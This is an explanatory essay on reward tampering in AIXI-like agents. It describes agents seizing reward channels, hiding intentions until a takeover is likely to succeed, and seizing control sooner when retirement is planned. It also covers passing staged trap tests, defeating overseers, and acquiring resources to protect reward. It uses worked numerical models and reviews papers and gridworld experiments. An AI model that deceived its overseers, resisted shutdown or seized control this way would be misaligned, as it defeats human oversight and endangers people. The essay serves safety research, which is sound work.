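Cohen accepts that some agents have a bias of this kind. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, the distal hypothesis, "I get reward when I win", is simple. The proximal hypothesis has to include a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and sends a reward when it registers a win. He expects a chess agent to take the distal hypothesis for granted and never spend time on the proximal one, however advanced it becomes. The agent would also struggle to run an experiment to distinguish the two, since it can only move pieces.

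He doesn't think the exception extends to agents that work in the wider world. The warehouse agent, for example, needs a model of scanners, networks and staff to run the deliveries. Once it has that model, it needs little extra description to specify that reward comes from the supervisor's button. The distal hypothesis might even be longer, because "the supervisor is satisfied with the deliveries" could be harder to define in a program than "the button is down".

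This reply makes a gap of thousands of bits implausible for such an agent, but it can't show that the gap is under 8 bits. The lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and a different machine could easily change the gap by more than 8 bits. So simplicity alone can't settle whether this agent would run the test, although a much longer horizon or a few suggestive accidents could.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues that even if the agent considers the intended hypothesis quite a bit more likely than the other, wireheading would probably be worth trying "just in case" when testing it would sacrifice little reward and the horizon is long. The calculation supports this argument when the difference in likelihood is moderate.

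As a second argument against a very strong bias, he suggests in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, that complete certainty about one account of the goal would limit an advanced agent's performance in many situations. For example, an agent that settled too early on what earns points would do badly in an unfamiliar game. This is a good reason to expect an advanced agent to keep considering several hypotheses, but it could still have a firm prejudice about cameras and be open-minded about nearly everything else, with little effect on its performance.

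### Telling the agent what reward means

Cohen argues that to tell an agent in words to make the world better, somebody would have to specify how that sentence enters the program that selects actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for turning a string of text into a program that follows it as intended, though he didn't claim that this was impossible. Language models act on written instructions, but developers train them to do so, partly with ratings, which leaves open what an agent would take the ratings to stand for.

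If AIXI's screen showed the message "The reward stands for the state of the world, not for what the camera sees," AIXI would treat it as one more observation. Both hypotheses can explain the message, because people who meant the reward that way would send it whichever hypothesis predicted the reward correctly. AIXI could believe the message as a description of what people intended and still expect a 1 after covering the lens with a 1. Its formula adds up the rewards it receives, whatever people meant by them. An agent built to treat its rewards as fallible evidence of what people want might discount that 1, but its designers would have to give it a different goal from AIXI's.

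One of the hosts suggested that designers hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as pressing a button. The proximal hypothesis can then become "reward is the number the camera records, unless someone presses the button", which fits all the training data just as well as the distal hypothesis does.

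The exception does make the proximal hypothesis slightly longer. Cohen thought that adding more exceptions might eventually create a large enough bias against that hypothesis, and he said he would be interested to see people investigate the idea. If the two hypotheses started at equal length and each exception added 3 bits, three exceptions would deter the agent in the illustration. However, the bits would add up only if each exception needed its own description. A general rule such as "unless people mark the reward as false" could cover all of them, and further examples would then add no bits.

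### Tests that people notice and tests that can't be undone

The illustration assumes that the agent loses only one step if a test fails. Now suppose there is some chance, whichever hypothesis is true, that people catch the agent holding up the paper and switch it off at once, so that it gets no further reward. The rest of the example stays the same.

| Chance of being caught and switched off | Belief in the proximal hypothesis needed |
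|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 20% or more | No belief is high enough |

An agent that already earns 0.8 per step can gain at most a quarter more by tampering, so even if it is certain of the proximal hypothesis, it won't accept a one in five chance of losing everything. An unfounded belief in a risk has the same effect as a real risk. If the agent gives a 1% probability to a hypothesis like Leike and Hutter's "hell", in which touching the camera means a reward of 0 forever, it also needs a belief of 4.4% in the proximal hypothesis before it will tamper. A dogmatic prior can therefore defeat the argument that the agent will tamper, even when the agent plans rationally and takes the proximal hypothesis seriously.

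Punishing an agent by lowering the number on the box deters it only while it believes the distal hypothesis. Under the proximal hypothesis, it can leave the paper in place and never see the lower number. Switching the agent off instead deters it under both hypotheses.

The agent also needs more confidence in the proximal hypothesis to justify a test it can't undo. If it can never remove the paper, it expects a reward of 1,000 under the proximal hypothesis and nothing under the distal one, compared with 800 for honest work. The test then has a higher expected reward than honest work only if the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above 80%.

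Cohen thinks the assumption that tests lose the agent little reward will usually hold anyway, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can generally find such a test. For example, it might briefly dim a lamp near the display while changing a bulb, which is less conspicuous than using a sheet of paper, and check whether its reward follows the image or the box. To rule out testing, the designers would have to ensure that every available experiment would lose the agent a lot of reward, including experiments they haven't thought of. But the agent's ingenuity is limited, since it has to judge the risk of getting caught before it has run the test.

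Some agents would test even when the expected loss outweighed the expected benefit, because their design makes them keep exploring. Cohen proved in his 2020 work on curiosity that an agent guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run, whatever its environment, has to "try everything" infinitely often. Any conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, must therefore either happen eventually or become inaccessible to the agent. For example, the agent will eventually put a sheet of paper in front of the camera unless it first loses the ability to do so.

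One possible solution Cohen describes is to give the agent nearly the maximum reward forever and design it to recognise that people have decided to do so. The agent could then stop exploring, but he notes that this would essentially freeze its behaviour, so it would no longer learn from its work.

### Winning the contest

A successful test gives the agent knowledge but not control. If it left the paper over the lens, people would notice and switch it off, so it would collect little reward over the next thousand steps. Cohen argues that to tamper for long, the agent would have to prevent people from interfering, and he accepts that this would mean taking over the world. He and his colleagues also argue that the agent would then put ever more resources into guarding its reward.

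The fifth assumption is meant to show that such a takeover is possible, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Being unable to imagine a proof that something is impossible is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't make it probable. One host observed that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. The assumption also depends on the agent having a wide range of actions. An agent that can only choose among delivery routes has far fewer ways to take control than one that can write to people and run programs. If an agent is confined enough, it might be possible to prove that it can't take over.

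The assumption about winning contests is close to true by definition, since an agent that kept losing winnable contests to people wouldn't count as sufficiently advanced. It remains uncertain whether and when anyone will build a sufficiently advanced agent. When one host suggested that such agents might be too advanced to build soon, Cohen said it was extremely unlikely that they are that hard to build. He found it plausible, though not particularly likely, that they could take another 80 years.

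The hosts also asked whether other advanced agents could protect people. Cohen replied that guards trained by reward would have their own reward channels and the same reason to seize them. The most capable agent could offer to run a program that secured maximum reward for all the agents, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. People could instead build a guard whose goal is to keep the first agent's reward at zero, but Cohen expected that stand-off to collapse as soon as either side gained an advantage. He assumes that the guards care about long-term reward and can trust the offer. A guard that counted only its next few rewards would gain little from a promise of maximum reward later, and one that doubted the promise would have to weigh the possible gain against the reward it was already earning.

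## Why the agent is useful first and turns later

Until an agent can win control of its reward from people, it has to earn that reward by doing what they ask. It may do so for years because it doesn't know it could take control. Or it may know this and keep working because an attempt would probably fail. People would see the same good service in both cases.

### Ignorance and patience

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the ignorant agent to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish. The training works while the bear is small, but the adult grizzly realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, so it has no more reason to do tricks. For an AI system, the reward is a number in a computer's memory. The system may never be able to change that number during training, because people watch it closely. But if it later learns how its training works,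 it can work out that each of its past successes came with a high value in that memory location. This is a version of the proximal hypothesis, and the agent can reach it by reasoning, without ever covering a camera. The comparison assumes that the agent wants the number as the bear wants the fish, which is true of AIXI by definition.

Before the warehouse agent discovers that it can reach the button, its best plan is to run the deliveries, and an inspector who could read all its plans would find nothing wrong with them. Once it believes strongly enough that tampering would work, it switches to tampering immediately if it can already keep people away from the button. Otherwise, it has a reason to wait. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, it would then need to stay in operation and hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control.

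### A model of the switch

A simple model with invented numbers shows how long a patient agent would wait before trying to seize its reward channel. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and can try only once. While people control the channel, they give it a reward of 0.8 per step. If it seizes the channel, it gets 1 per step from then on. If it fails, people switch it off and it gets 0. Its chance of success is 50% now and will be 95% after 20 steps.

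| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 100 × 0.8 | 80 |
| Seize now | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Cooperate for 20 steps, then seize | 20 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 80 | 92 |

The agent therefore works for 20 steps and then turns. To get a general rule, let *n* be the number of steps left, *p* the chance of success and *r* the reward per step under human control. Seizing now is better than cooperating to the end only if

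$$pn > rn, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > r$$

The number of steps cancels out because a failure loses all the reward the agent would have earned, and that loss grows with the horizon as fast as the reward for success does. An agent with a million steps left therefore also needs a chance of success above 80%. A longer horizon did make a test more attractive in the example with the sheet of paper over the lens, because a failed test there lost only one step's reward.

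Even when its chance exceeds the reward rate, the agent may do better to wait. Suppose its chance rises steadily from 50% to 95% over the 20 steps. It passes 80% by step 14, but an attempt then would bring an expected total of only about 81, compared with 92 at step 20. If *p′* is the chance of success one step later, waiting for that step is better than seizing now when

$$(p' - p)(n - 1) > p - r$$

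The left side is the improvement in the agent's chance, multiplied by the number of steps over which it would benefit. The right side is what the agent loses by working for one more step. With a 95% chance and 80 steps left, the agent should keep waiting if its chance is still rising by more than about 0.19 percentage points per step. With a million steps left, a rise of 0.000015 points per step is enough. So a longer horizon can make the agent look reliable for longer.

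People can delay the switch by giving the agent more reward. At a reward of 0.97 per step, cooperating throughout earns 97, while working for 20 steps and then seizing the reward channel with a 95% chance of success earns an expected 95.4, so the agent keeps working. But if its chance of success reaches 99% at step 20, the expected total from seizing rises to 98.6, and the agent seizes the channel. For any reward rate below 1, a high enough chance of success makes seizing the better choice. The gain in this example is only 1.6, however, so even a small further loss from seizing the channel would cancel it.

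The turn isn't inevitable in this model. If good security keeps the chance of success below the reward rate for all 100 steps, the agent serves people to the end. The chance of success could also stay low long after the agent becomes more capable than people, because the agent has to keep control of the channel after seizing it. *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn* points out that an AI able to defeat humanity would still need enough robots and energy to run industry without people.

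A plan to replace the agent has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent learns at step 20 that people will retire it at step 50. Cooperation now brings a further reward of only 30 × 0.8 = 24, whereas a successful seizure would also prevent its retirement and bring 80. The chance of success it needs to prefer seizure falls from 80% to 24/80, or 30%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise suggests that an AI might accept a greater risk of discovery if it knew that a new version was about to replace it.

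### Would AIXI refuse, as people refuse drugs?

The model also assumes that the agent survives to collect the reward it has seized. Hutter's comparison with hard drugs, which he repeated in his 2005 book on universal AI, is a reason to doubt that assumption. His later paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives death as the reason the long-term reward would be small. If the agent in the model survived only 10 steps after a successful seizure, it would gain at most 10 by seizing now and would be much better off working for 80.

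Hutter's 2005 remark was about an agent that has no people to manipulate and whose reward helps it survive, a narrower case than the later debate considered. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping its battery charged could rewire the gauge to read "full", but it would then get the maximum reward only until the battery ran flat. Hutter regarded the manipulation of human teachers as a general problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI.

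Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that agents like AIXI would wipe out their users and take control of their reward buttons as soon as they could do so safely. A critic had argued that developers would train an AI to ask for clarification and would scrap one that misread simple instructions, long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that a weak agent would ask for clarification to keep people from typing "Bad AI!", but that a strong one could stop them from typing.

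Yudkowsky also wrote that Hutter had come to agree with him about AIXI. When a forum user asked Hutter about this, Hutter denied ever having said so and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have misremembered. Hutter's published position later changed. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, cites Ring and Orseau and gives AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as the reason nobody can make it solve arbitrary tasks.

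*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues against reward maximisers in general. Appendix B of the draft, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", argues that they will tamper with their reward if they become intelligent enough. Such an agent has a reason to predict what the people who reward it will do, and to manipulate them if it can. Greater intelligence affects when the agent tampers, because it helps the agent discover the opportunity and raises its chance of success.

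Tyler (2011) recommended the paper *Learning What to Value* in a newsgroup thread of the same name. One reader, Curt Welch, accepted the argument about reward maximisers but expected a race between the agents' intelligence and their designers' precautions. He imagined a machine whose reward was so closely tied to its other workings that tampering would destroy the machine before it could collect the reward. That machine would have Hutter's reason not to tamper, but an agent able to protect its own power supply would not.

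### What a good record can show

Before an agent turns, people can judge it by its record. Suppose they consider it 60% likely to be a lasting friend, which would never seize the reward channel, 20% likely to be temporarily friendly, and 20% likely to be careless, with a 1% chance of causing a visible incident on any given day. It then works for 500 days without an incident. A careless agent would do this with a probability of 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, while either of the others would certainly do it.

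| Kind of agent | Probability at the start | Probability after 500 good days |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting friend | 60% | 74.9% |
| Temporarily friendly | 20% | 25.0% |
| Careless | 20% | 0.2% |

The record is strong evidence that the agent isn't careless. But lasting friendliness is still three times as likely as temporary friendliness, as it was on the first day, and another 5,000 good days wouldn't change that ratio. The probability that the agent is only temporarily friendly has gone up, because carelessness has become less likely. Cohen's agent has the same difficulty with the box and the camera, since it can't tell two explanations apart while they predict the same observations.

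An agent can pass a test and behave differently afterwards without being intelligent. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) describes digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while researchers tested how fast they replicated, then sped up again when the test ended. Selection alone produced this behavior, so the organisms didn't need to understand the test.

To tell a lasting friend from a temporary one, people need to see how the agent behaves when it believes it could seize the reward channel without being stopped. Giving it a real opportunity would be dangerous, but they could stage a false one, such as an unguarded reward button that isn't connected to anything. A temporary friend would press the button if it believed the opportunity was real, while a lasting friend would leave it alone.

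A suspicious agent could pass this test. Suppose it thinks a real opportunity would give it a 95% chance of success, expects no better one later, and assigns a probability *q* to a trap that would get it switched off. With a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work, it makes the attempt only if

$$0.95(1 - q) > 0.8, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < 16\%$$

If it expected only 0.3 per step from honest work, it would make the attempt at any *q* below 68%. The generous rewards that delay the switch therefore also make it harder for a trap to expose an agent that would turn later. People could lower the reward before the test, but a sudden cut might make the agent suspicious.

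People could also try to inspect the agent's internal workings. A patient agent must store or compute a plan to seize the reward channel, and a good enough inspection would find it. An ignorant agent has no such plan yet, so people would have to tell it about the opportunity in a secure setting and see how its plans changed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cautions that current methods for detecting deception inside AI systems may find it but can't certify its absence. If people discard every system they catch, they may also select the ones that hide deception best.

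### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls the switch a "treacherous turn". One of his examples is an AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor. The AI thinks of turning the sponsor into "a grinning idiot", which would achieve the goal better than anything the sponsor had in mind. If the AI is already too powerful for anyone to stop, it acts on the idea immediately. If it isn't, it may conceal the idea until nobody can resist. The term therefore covers both agents that haven't yet thought of such a plan and agents that have one and are waiting, and it applies to agents with many goals besides reward.

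The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed with Bostrom's account of the danger. His review essay *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), which shares its main title with Bostrom's book, responds to Bostrom's case that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the alternative associated with Goertzel, the "sordid stumble", an AI that lacks human values shows this before it can deceive people about it. Lies have to stay consistent with one another and with everything people can check, so an AI's first lies should be fairly easy to catch.

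The switching model suggests that an agent can also stumble by overestimating its chance of success, since it acts on its own estimate. An inexperienced agent that believes its chance is 95% when it is really 10% will make the attempt and will probably fail where its developers can see it. They would then know what it was trying to do while they could still switch it off.

Goertzel's argument is strongest for an agent that discovers how to tamper with its reward while it is still weak, since it then has to keep up a deception it isn't yet good at. An agent that sees no practical way to tamper until it is far more capable than people has nothing to lie about before then. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on LessWrong, adds that stumbles are less likely if many tasks encourage an AI to become more capable while few encourage it to have exactly the same goals as people. *Superintelligent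 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that by 2025 researchers had reported deceptive behaviour in several leading AI systems. These cases fit Goertzel's prediction in that people noticed them, but they don't show how many deceptions people missed.

Both predictions could come true, one after the other. Early agents might stumble, and later ones might turn successfully because of how people responded.

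### A shopkeeper, a bow and a heart machine

*A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) describes how this could happen in a small world based on a Legend of Zelda video game. An agent called L gets its reward from hearts. A shopkeeper, S, wants crystals and has a machine that produces hearts, which S uses to reward L for each crystal. L could operate the machine itself, so S surrounds the machine with ice. S also has a button that kills L and resets it, with a large penalty in hearts. The map also contains a bow that can destroy ice and kill S, and L has to be allowed to use it because some crystals are behind ice too.

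Each precaution makes misbehaviour harder but also more harmful. Without the ice and the button, L could take hearts without harming S. With them, the only effective way for L to get the maximum reward is to kill S first.

S can easily keep control in this world by forbidding L to bring the bow within range. Armstrong therefore imagines a richer world with many useful "cheat codes", one of which would eliminate S. S can't tell in advance which one. To seize the machine, L must be able to overcome S, know that it can, and want to do so. S must be unaware of this, and L must know that S is unaware.

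He then supposes that random mutations change L's design and S copies the versions that please it most. Rudeness to other agents might help L collect crystals faster, but S takes it as a bad sign and shuts down any version that is visibly rude. Polite versions collect fewer crystals, so the most successful versions are rude for reasons that lie in the parts of their code S finds hardest to understand. Selection has produced a mechanism for hiding motives from S, even though no version started out with a motive to deceive. Later versions can use the same mechanism to hide a plan to take the hearts.

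Armstrong's argument is about selection, and he didn't simulate it. It explains well why punishing visible faults could encourage hidden ones. The last steps are weaker because he assumes that L will later use the machinery for dangerous goals and eventually become powerful enough to defeat S.

Trazzi (2018) did build a much simpler simulation, described in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, each arrow the agent shoots has a 50% chance of killing the shopkeeper. After that, the agent has a "bow of light" that never fails. The agent gains 1 point for each heart. It loses 10 points if it shoots at the shopkeeper and fails to kill him, and 100 if it tries to use the heart machine while he is alive. After about 2,000 episodes, the agent had learned to deliver crystals until it received the bow of light, then kill the shopkeeper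 and use the machine.

Trazzi acknowledged that the agent hadn't modelled its supervisor or concealed any intentions. It had learned one behaviour for each bow by trial and error. A reader objected that in a real treacherous turn the agent would predict the benefit before making any open attempt, and that repeated punished attempts are closer to Goertzel's stumble. Trazzi agreed that the simulation didn't yet correctly illustrate a treacherous turn. A separate comment on the post suggests thinking of the first 1,999 episodes as taking place in the agent's mind before it acts for real. AIXI does plan this way, simulating futures under each of its hypotheses, but Trazzi's agent had no model of the world to simulate with.

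Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Trazzi's result was also fragile. Trazzi had used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward expected from each action in each situation. Only the outcome of an early shot varied in the agent's small world, so the agent could memorise a sequence of moves, and it failed completely if it started from a different square.

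Ashcraft and colleagues then tried deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network that can handle more variety. They placed the objects at random and adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper would always bring more reward once the agent had the bow of light. The agent still never learned to turn on the shopkeeper. Once it could collect crystals, it stopped exploring and only collected crystals.

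The researchers could get the agent to turn on the shopkeeper only by training it to do so directly. They trained it in eight copies of the world. In four, the agent never had the bow of light and was rewarded only for crystals. In the other four, it always had the bow and was rewarded only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They then tested the agent in episodes where it received the bow partway through. It left the shopkeeper alone before that point and shot at him afterwards in 88 of 100 episodes.

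The agents that kept collecting crystals did so because they never found the option with the higher reward, much as AIXI can fail to learn the value of an action it avoids. They were no more loyal to the shopkeeper than Trazzi's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent that learns only by trial and error may not discover that turning would bring it more reward, even in a very small world. We can learn little from it about an agent that could work out the bow's effect before firing an arrow.

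## What the agent does once it controls its reward

Suppose the warehouse agent tries to seize its reward button and succeeds. It holds the button down, receives a 1 in every cycle, and is strong enough that people can't easily take the button back. Orseau argues that once people can no longer threaten or force such an agent, it can pursue its goal without any consideration for them and will see them only as tools.

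Opinions differ more about what the agent would do with that freedom. It might do nothing but press the button. It might withdraw to a safe place with its own energy supply, such as a solar-powered spacecraft, and press the button there. Or it might kill everyone who could ever interfere. All three plans give it a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle if nothing goes wrong, so its choice depends on what it thinks could go wrong.

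### The case for idleness

If AIXI will receive the maximum reward in every remaining cycle whatever else it does, it values building a spacecraft and sitting still equally. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking whichever tied action comes first in a fixed order, so an agent in this position would repeat one arbitrary action for the rest of its life. The agent in Aslanides's maze was similarly indifferent among its actions once it had reached the blue tile.

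If the agent could rewrite its own hardware, it might even reduce itself to a feedback loop that only triggers the reward. The loop would need no thought and hardly any energy, so it would have no reason to compete with people for anything. The agent would do its job until it could tamper with its reward, and then stop.

In a 2024 talk, *ASI Safety via AIXI*, Hutter reportedly conjectured instead that an agent that wireheads would still act to preserve itself, including by acquiring power over resources. He offered this as a problem for an ambitious doctoral student to prove or disprove.

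An agent that has shrunk itself to a loop can't detect someone coming to unplug it. If the agent expects threats, it does better to keep thinking, or at least to build reliable guards before it shrinks. It will therefore go idle only if it believes its reward is already as safe as it can make it.

### The survival agent

In the delusion box model alone, nothing can harm the agent, so it has nothing to guard against. In the second stage of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where the world can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs the code stored there. Each action now has a third part, which describes the code the agent proposes to run next, and the environment's reply includes the code that will actually run.

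They then define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle if its code is unchanged and 0 if it isn't. Their Statement 6 is that the best reward agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent, under these conditions:

- The reward agent already knows the true environment and has nothing to learn.
- Its code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zeros.
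- The box can overwrite the reward without hiding any other information from the agent.

An intact agent sets the box to 1, so its reward is 1. If its code has changed, the simpleton is running, and the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they choose the same actions.

This argument depends heavily on the simpleton. If the world could replace the agent with a simple loop that sets the box to 1, the reward agent would still get the maximum reward after the replacement but the survival agent would get nothing, so the two would no longer be equivalent. Ring and Orseau's conditions exclude this loop, which would let the agent stop acting. But even if the loop were possible, the reward agent would accept it only if it expected the loop to last as long as the agent itself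 would. In a world with threats, an agent that can anticipate them should generally last longer than the loop.

Ring and Orseau think their special case applies more generally, and that real reward agents with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They assume, without proving it, that a learning agent would behave similarly.

They also suggest that the goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate threats, or negotiate with its environment to make itself safe enough to use the box for a long time. This agent needs to find safety first because it has to blind itself when it fakes its observations. The reward agent can see the world throughout, so it could keep using all three methods while its reward stays at 1.

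A survival agent needn't be ambitious, however. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the agent's code for one step and then restoring it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even makes it safer. Such an agent could withdraw into a narrow, timid routine.

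### What a little more safety is worth

To see how much an agent would gain by guarding its reward, suppose it has 1,000 steps left and gets 1 per step until something interrupts it for good. If the risk of interruption is *q* per step, the agent expects a total reward of

$$(1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots + (1-q)^{1000}$$

| Risk of interruption per step | Chance of lasting all 1,000 steps | Expected total reward |
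|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 632 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 952 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 995 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 999.5 |

Cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% gains the agent 320 points of expected reward. The next tenfold cut gains it 43, and the one after that about 4.5. The agent already gets the maximum reward at every step it survives, so it can gain more only by cutting the risk further. A strict maximiser will pursue the remaining half point too, if it can do so without taking a larger risk.

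The agent can always use more energy and material to make its reward slightly safer, for instance by adding spare computers, thicker walls or defences against asteroids. Cohen and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue, according to the University of Oxford, that under two assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

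More resources don't always make the agent more secure, since extra machinery can break down and rapid expansion could alarm people who would otherwise have left it alone. But the claim requires only that the agent could use the next unit of energy in some way that lowers the risk overall. That seems likely for an agent with many options, at least until it has taken most of what is within reach.

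Withdrawal has a better case when the agent would have to gamble to gain more safety. Suppose it has already retreated to a place where the risk is 0.01% per step. Killing everyone would cut the risk to 0.001%, but a failed attempt would end its reward at once. If *p* is its chance of success, attacking is better than staying put only if

$$995p > 952, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 96\%$$

If the agent were still in the warehouse, with a 0.1% risk, about a 64% chance of success would be enough to justify an attack. A safe retreat therefore removes much of the reason to attack.

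This changes if the agent has a million steps left. At a risk of 0.01% per step, something will almost certainly interrupt it long before the end, so it expects a total reward of only about 10,000 out of a possible million. At 0.001%, it expects about 100,000. It would then attack even if its chance of success were only slightly above 10%, unless it expected a better opportunity later. A retreat that would satisfy an agent with a short horizon therefore still leaves most of this agent's possible reward at risk.

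### Does AIXI understand that it can die?

These calculations assume that the agent knows it can be interrupted. That assumption is doubtful for AIXI because it reasons as if it were outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

An approximation of AIXI running on a computer in the warehouse could still learn to defend the button, because its reward would drop whenever people took the button away. But it might not see why the computer needs protecting, and might hold the button until the electricity ran out.

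AIXI can represent its own end, even though nobody designed it to. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to all its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a 3% chance of never observing anything again.

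Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 follows from the formula, which adds nothing for cycles that never happen, and isn't written anywhere in the agent's design. An agent can therefore avoid death competently without having any explicit concept of death that its designers could find.

The result has a strange consequence. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every plan equally. But the value of death stays at 0. Take an agent with 10 steps left that can either keep working or take an action that is certain to kill it:

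| Range of rewards | Ten more steps of good work | Death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0 | Work |
| −1 to 0 | 10 × −0.2 = −2 | 0 | Die |

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent seeks certain death whenever an action would bring it about. So whether this agent tries to survive depends on where its designers set the range of rewards relative to zero.

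They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI before it becomes dangerous. Death counts as a reward of 0, so an agent with negative rewards would work while it was too weak to destroy itself, then destroy itself once it could. Its designers wouldn't have to define a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get round. If the agent seized its reward channel instead, the most it could give itself would be 0 per step. That is no better than death, so it would have no reason to guard the channel.

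Martin and colleagues warn that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a significant design problem. The agent wouldn't care who died with it. If people tried to keep it running, it would have a reason to overpower them, just as a self-preserving agent would if they tried to shut it down.

The tripwire also depends on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is as natural to read it as total ignorance about what happens next. A cautious agent might then assign the missing probability to the worst outcome still possible. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst outcome is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent acts as before. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst outcome is −1 forever, and the action that looked like an escape under the death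 reading becomes the least attractive.

### An agent that grows sure of its survival

Even if AIXI can represent death, it is bad at learning how likely death is. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 2% chance of death at every step. It then survives 200 steps. Under the risky hypothesis, the probability of this was 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 1.8%, so AIXI now considers the safe hypothesis 57 times as likely, even though the true risk could still be 2%. The only possible evidence for the risky hypothesis was AIXI's own death, which it can't learn from.

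Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance that the actions it takes will kill it falls to zero in the long run, whatever the real danger. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, since it never tests the ones it avoids.

This suggests that what the agent does after it seizes the reward channel could depend on how it starts. If it leaves its power cable unguarded and survives long enough, it will come to believe that it doesn't need a guard, and may end up idle. If it posts a guard from the first day, it never finds out what happens without one and could keep the guard indefinitely. People who only try to take back the button are still at risk, despite the theorem and AIXI's place outside the world, because the agent can survive losing the button, see its reward fall, and learn to prevent the loss.

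An agent designed as part of its world might understand death better than AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter examine several such designs, including reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself, and joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as events explained by the same rules as everything else. They show that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a world that copies its last action back to it, but only if an adversary picks the actions. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. Any agent people build will run on a physical computer, and if it models the world well enough to seize a reward channel, it will probably understand what an off switch does. AIXI's failure to understand death is therefore weak evidence that a real agent would remain passive.

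### Power as a tie-breaker, override as a cost

The argument that the agent would become idle relies on a tie between plans that all bring the maximum reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) describes a drive for empowerment that would break the tie. Empowerment measures how far an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. An agent facing eight doors to eight different rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one in a locked cell has none. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that only maximises reward may be indifferent between them, while one that also seeks empowerment picks the region where it has more control. After seizing the reward channel, the empowerment-seeking agent would keep gathering power even if that made its reward no safer.

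Hayashi and Takahashi argue that universal agents have a drive towards empowerment, but their derivation is less convincing than their example. They work with Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. One term in their version of its objective measures the gap between its predicted actions and the best ones. The gap closes as the agent improves, and they count this as maximising an approximate measure of empowerment. But closing the gap only raises the approximate measure to the empowerment that the best plan provides. If the best plan is to stay in one room and hold down a button, a perfect Self-AIXI will do that. They report no experiments, so the drive remains a possibility for agents with a separate empowerment bonus.

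Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a more direct reason for an agent to care about the people it has defeated. Let *X* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, *v* the chance that somebody does, and *L* the average loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve

$$X - vL$$

so it gains from any reduction in *v*, other things being equal. Clark limits the claim to goals that take time to achieve and don't by definition require human welfare. The agent must also believe that people's interventions never correct its mistakes. "Keep the reward at 1" fits all of this, since an intervention could only lower a reward that is already at its maximum.

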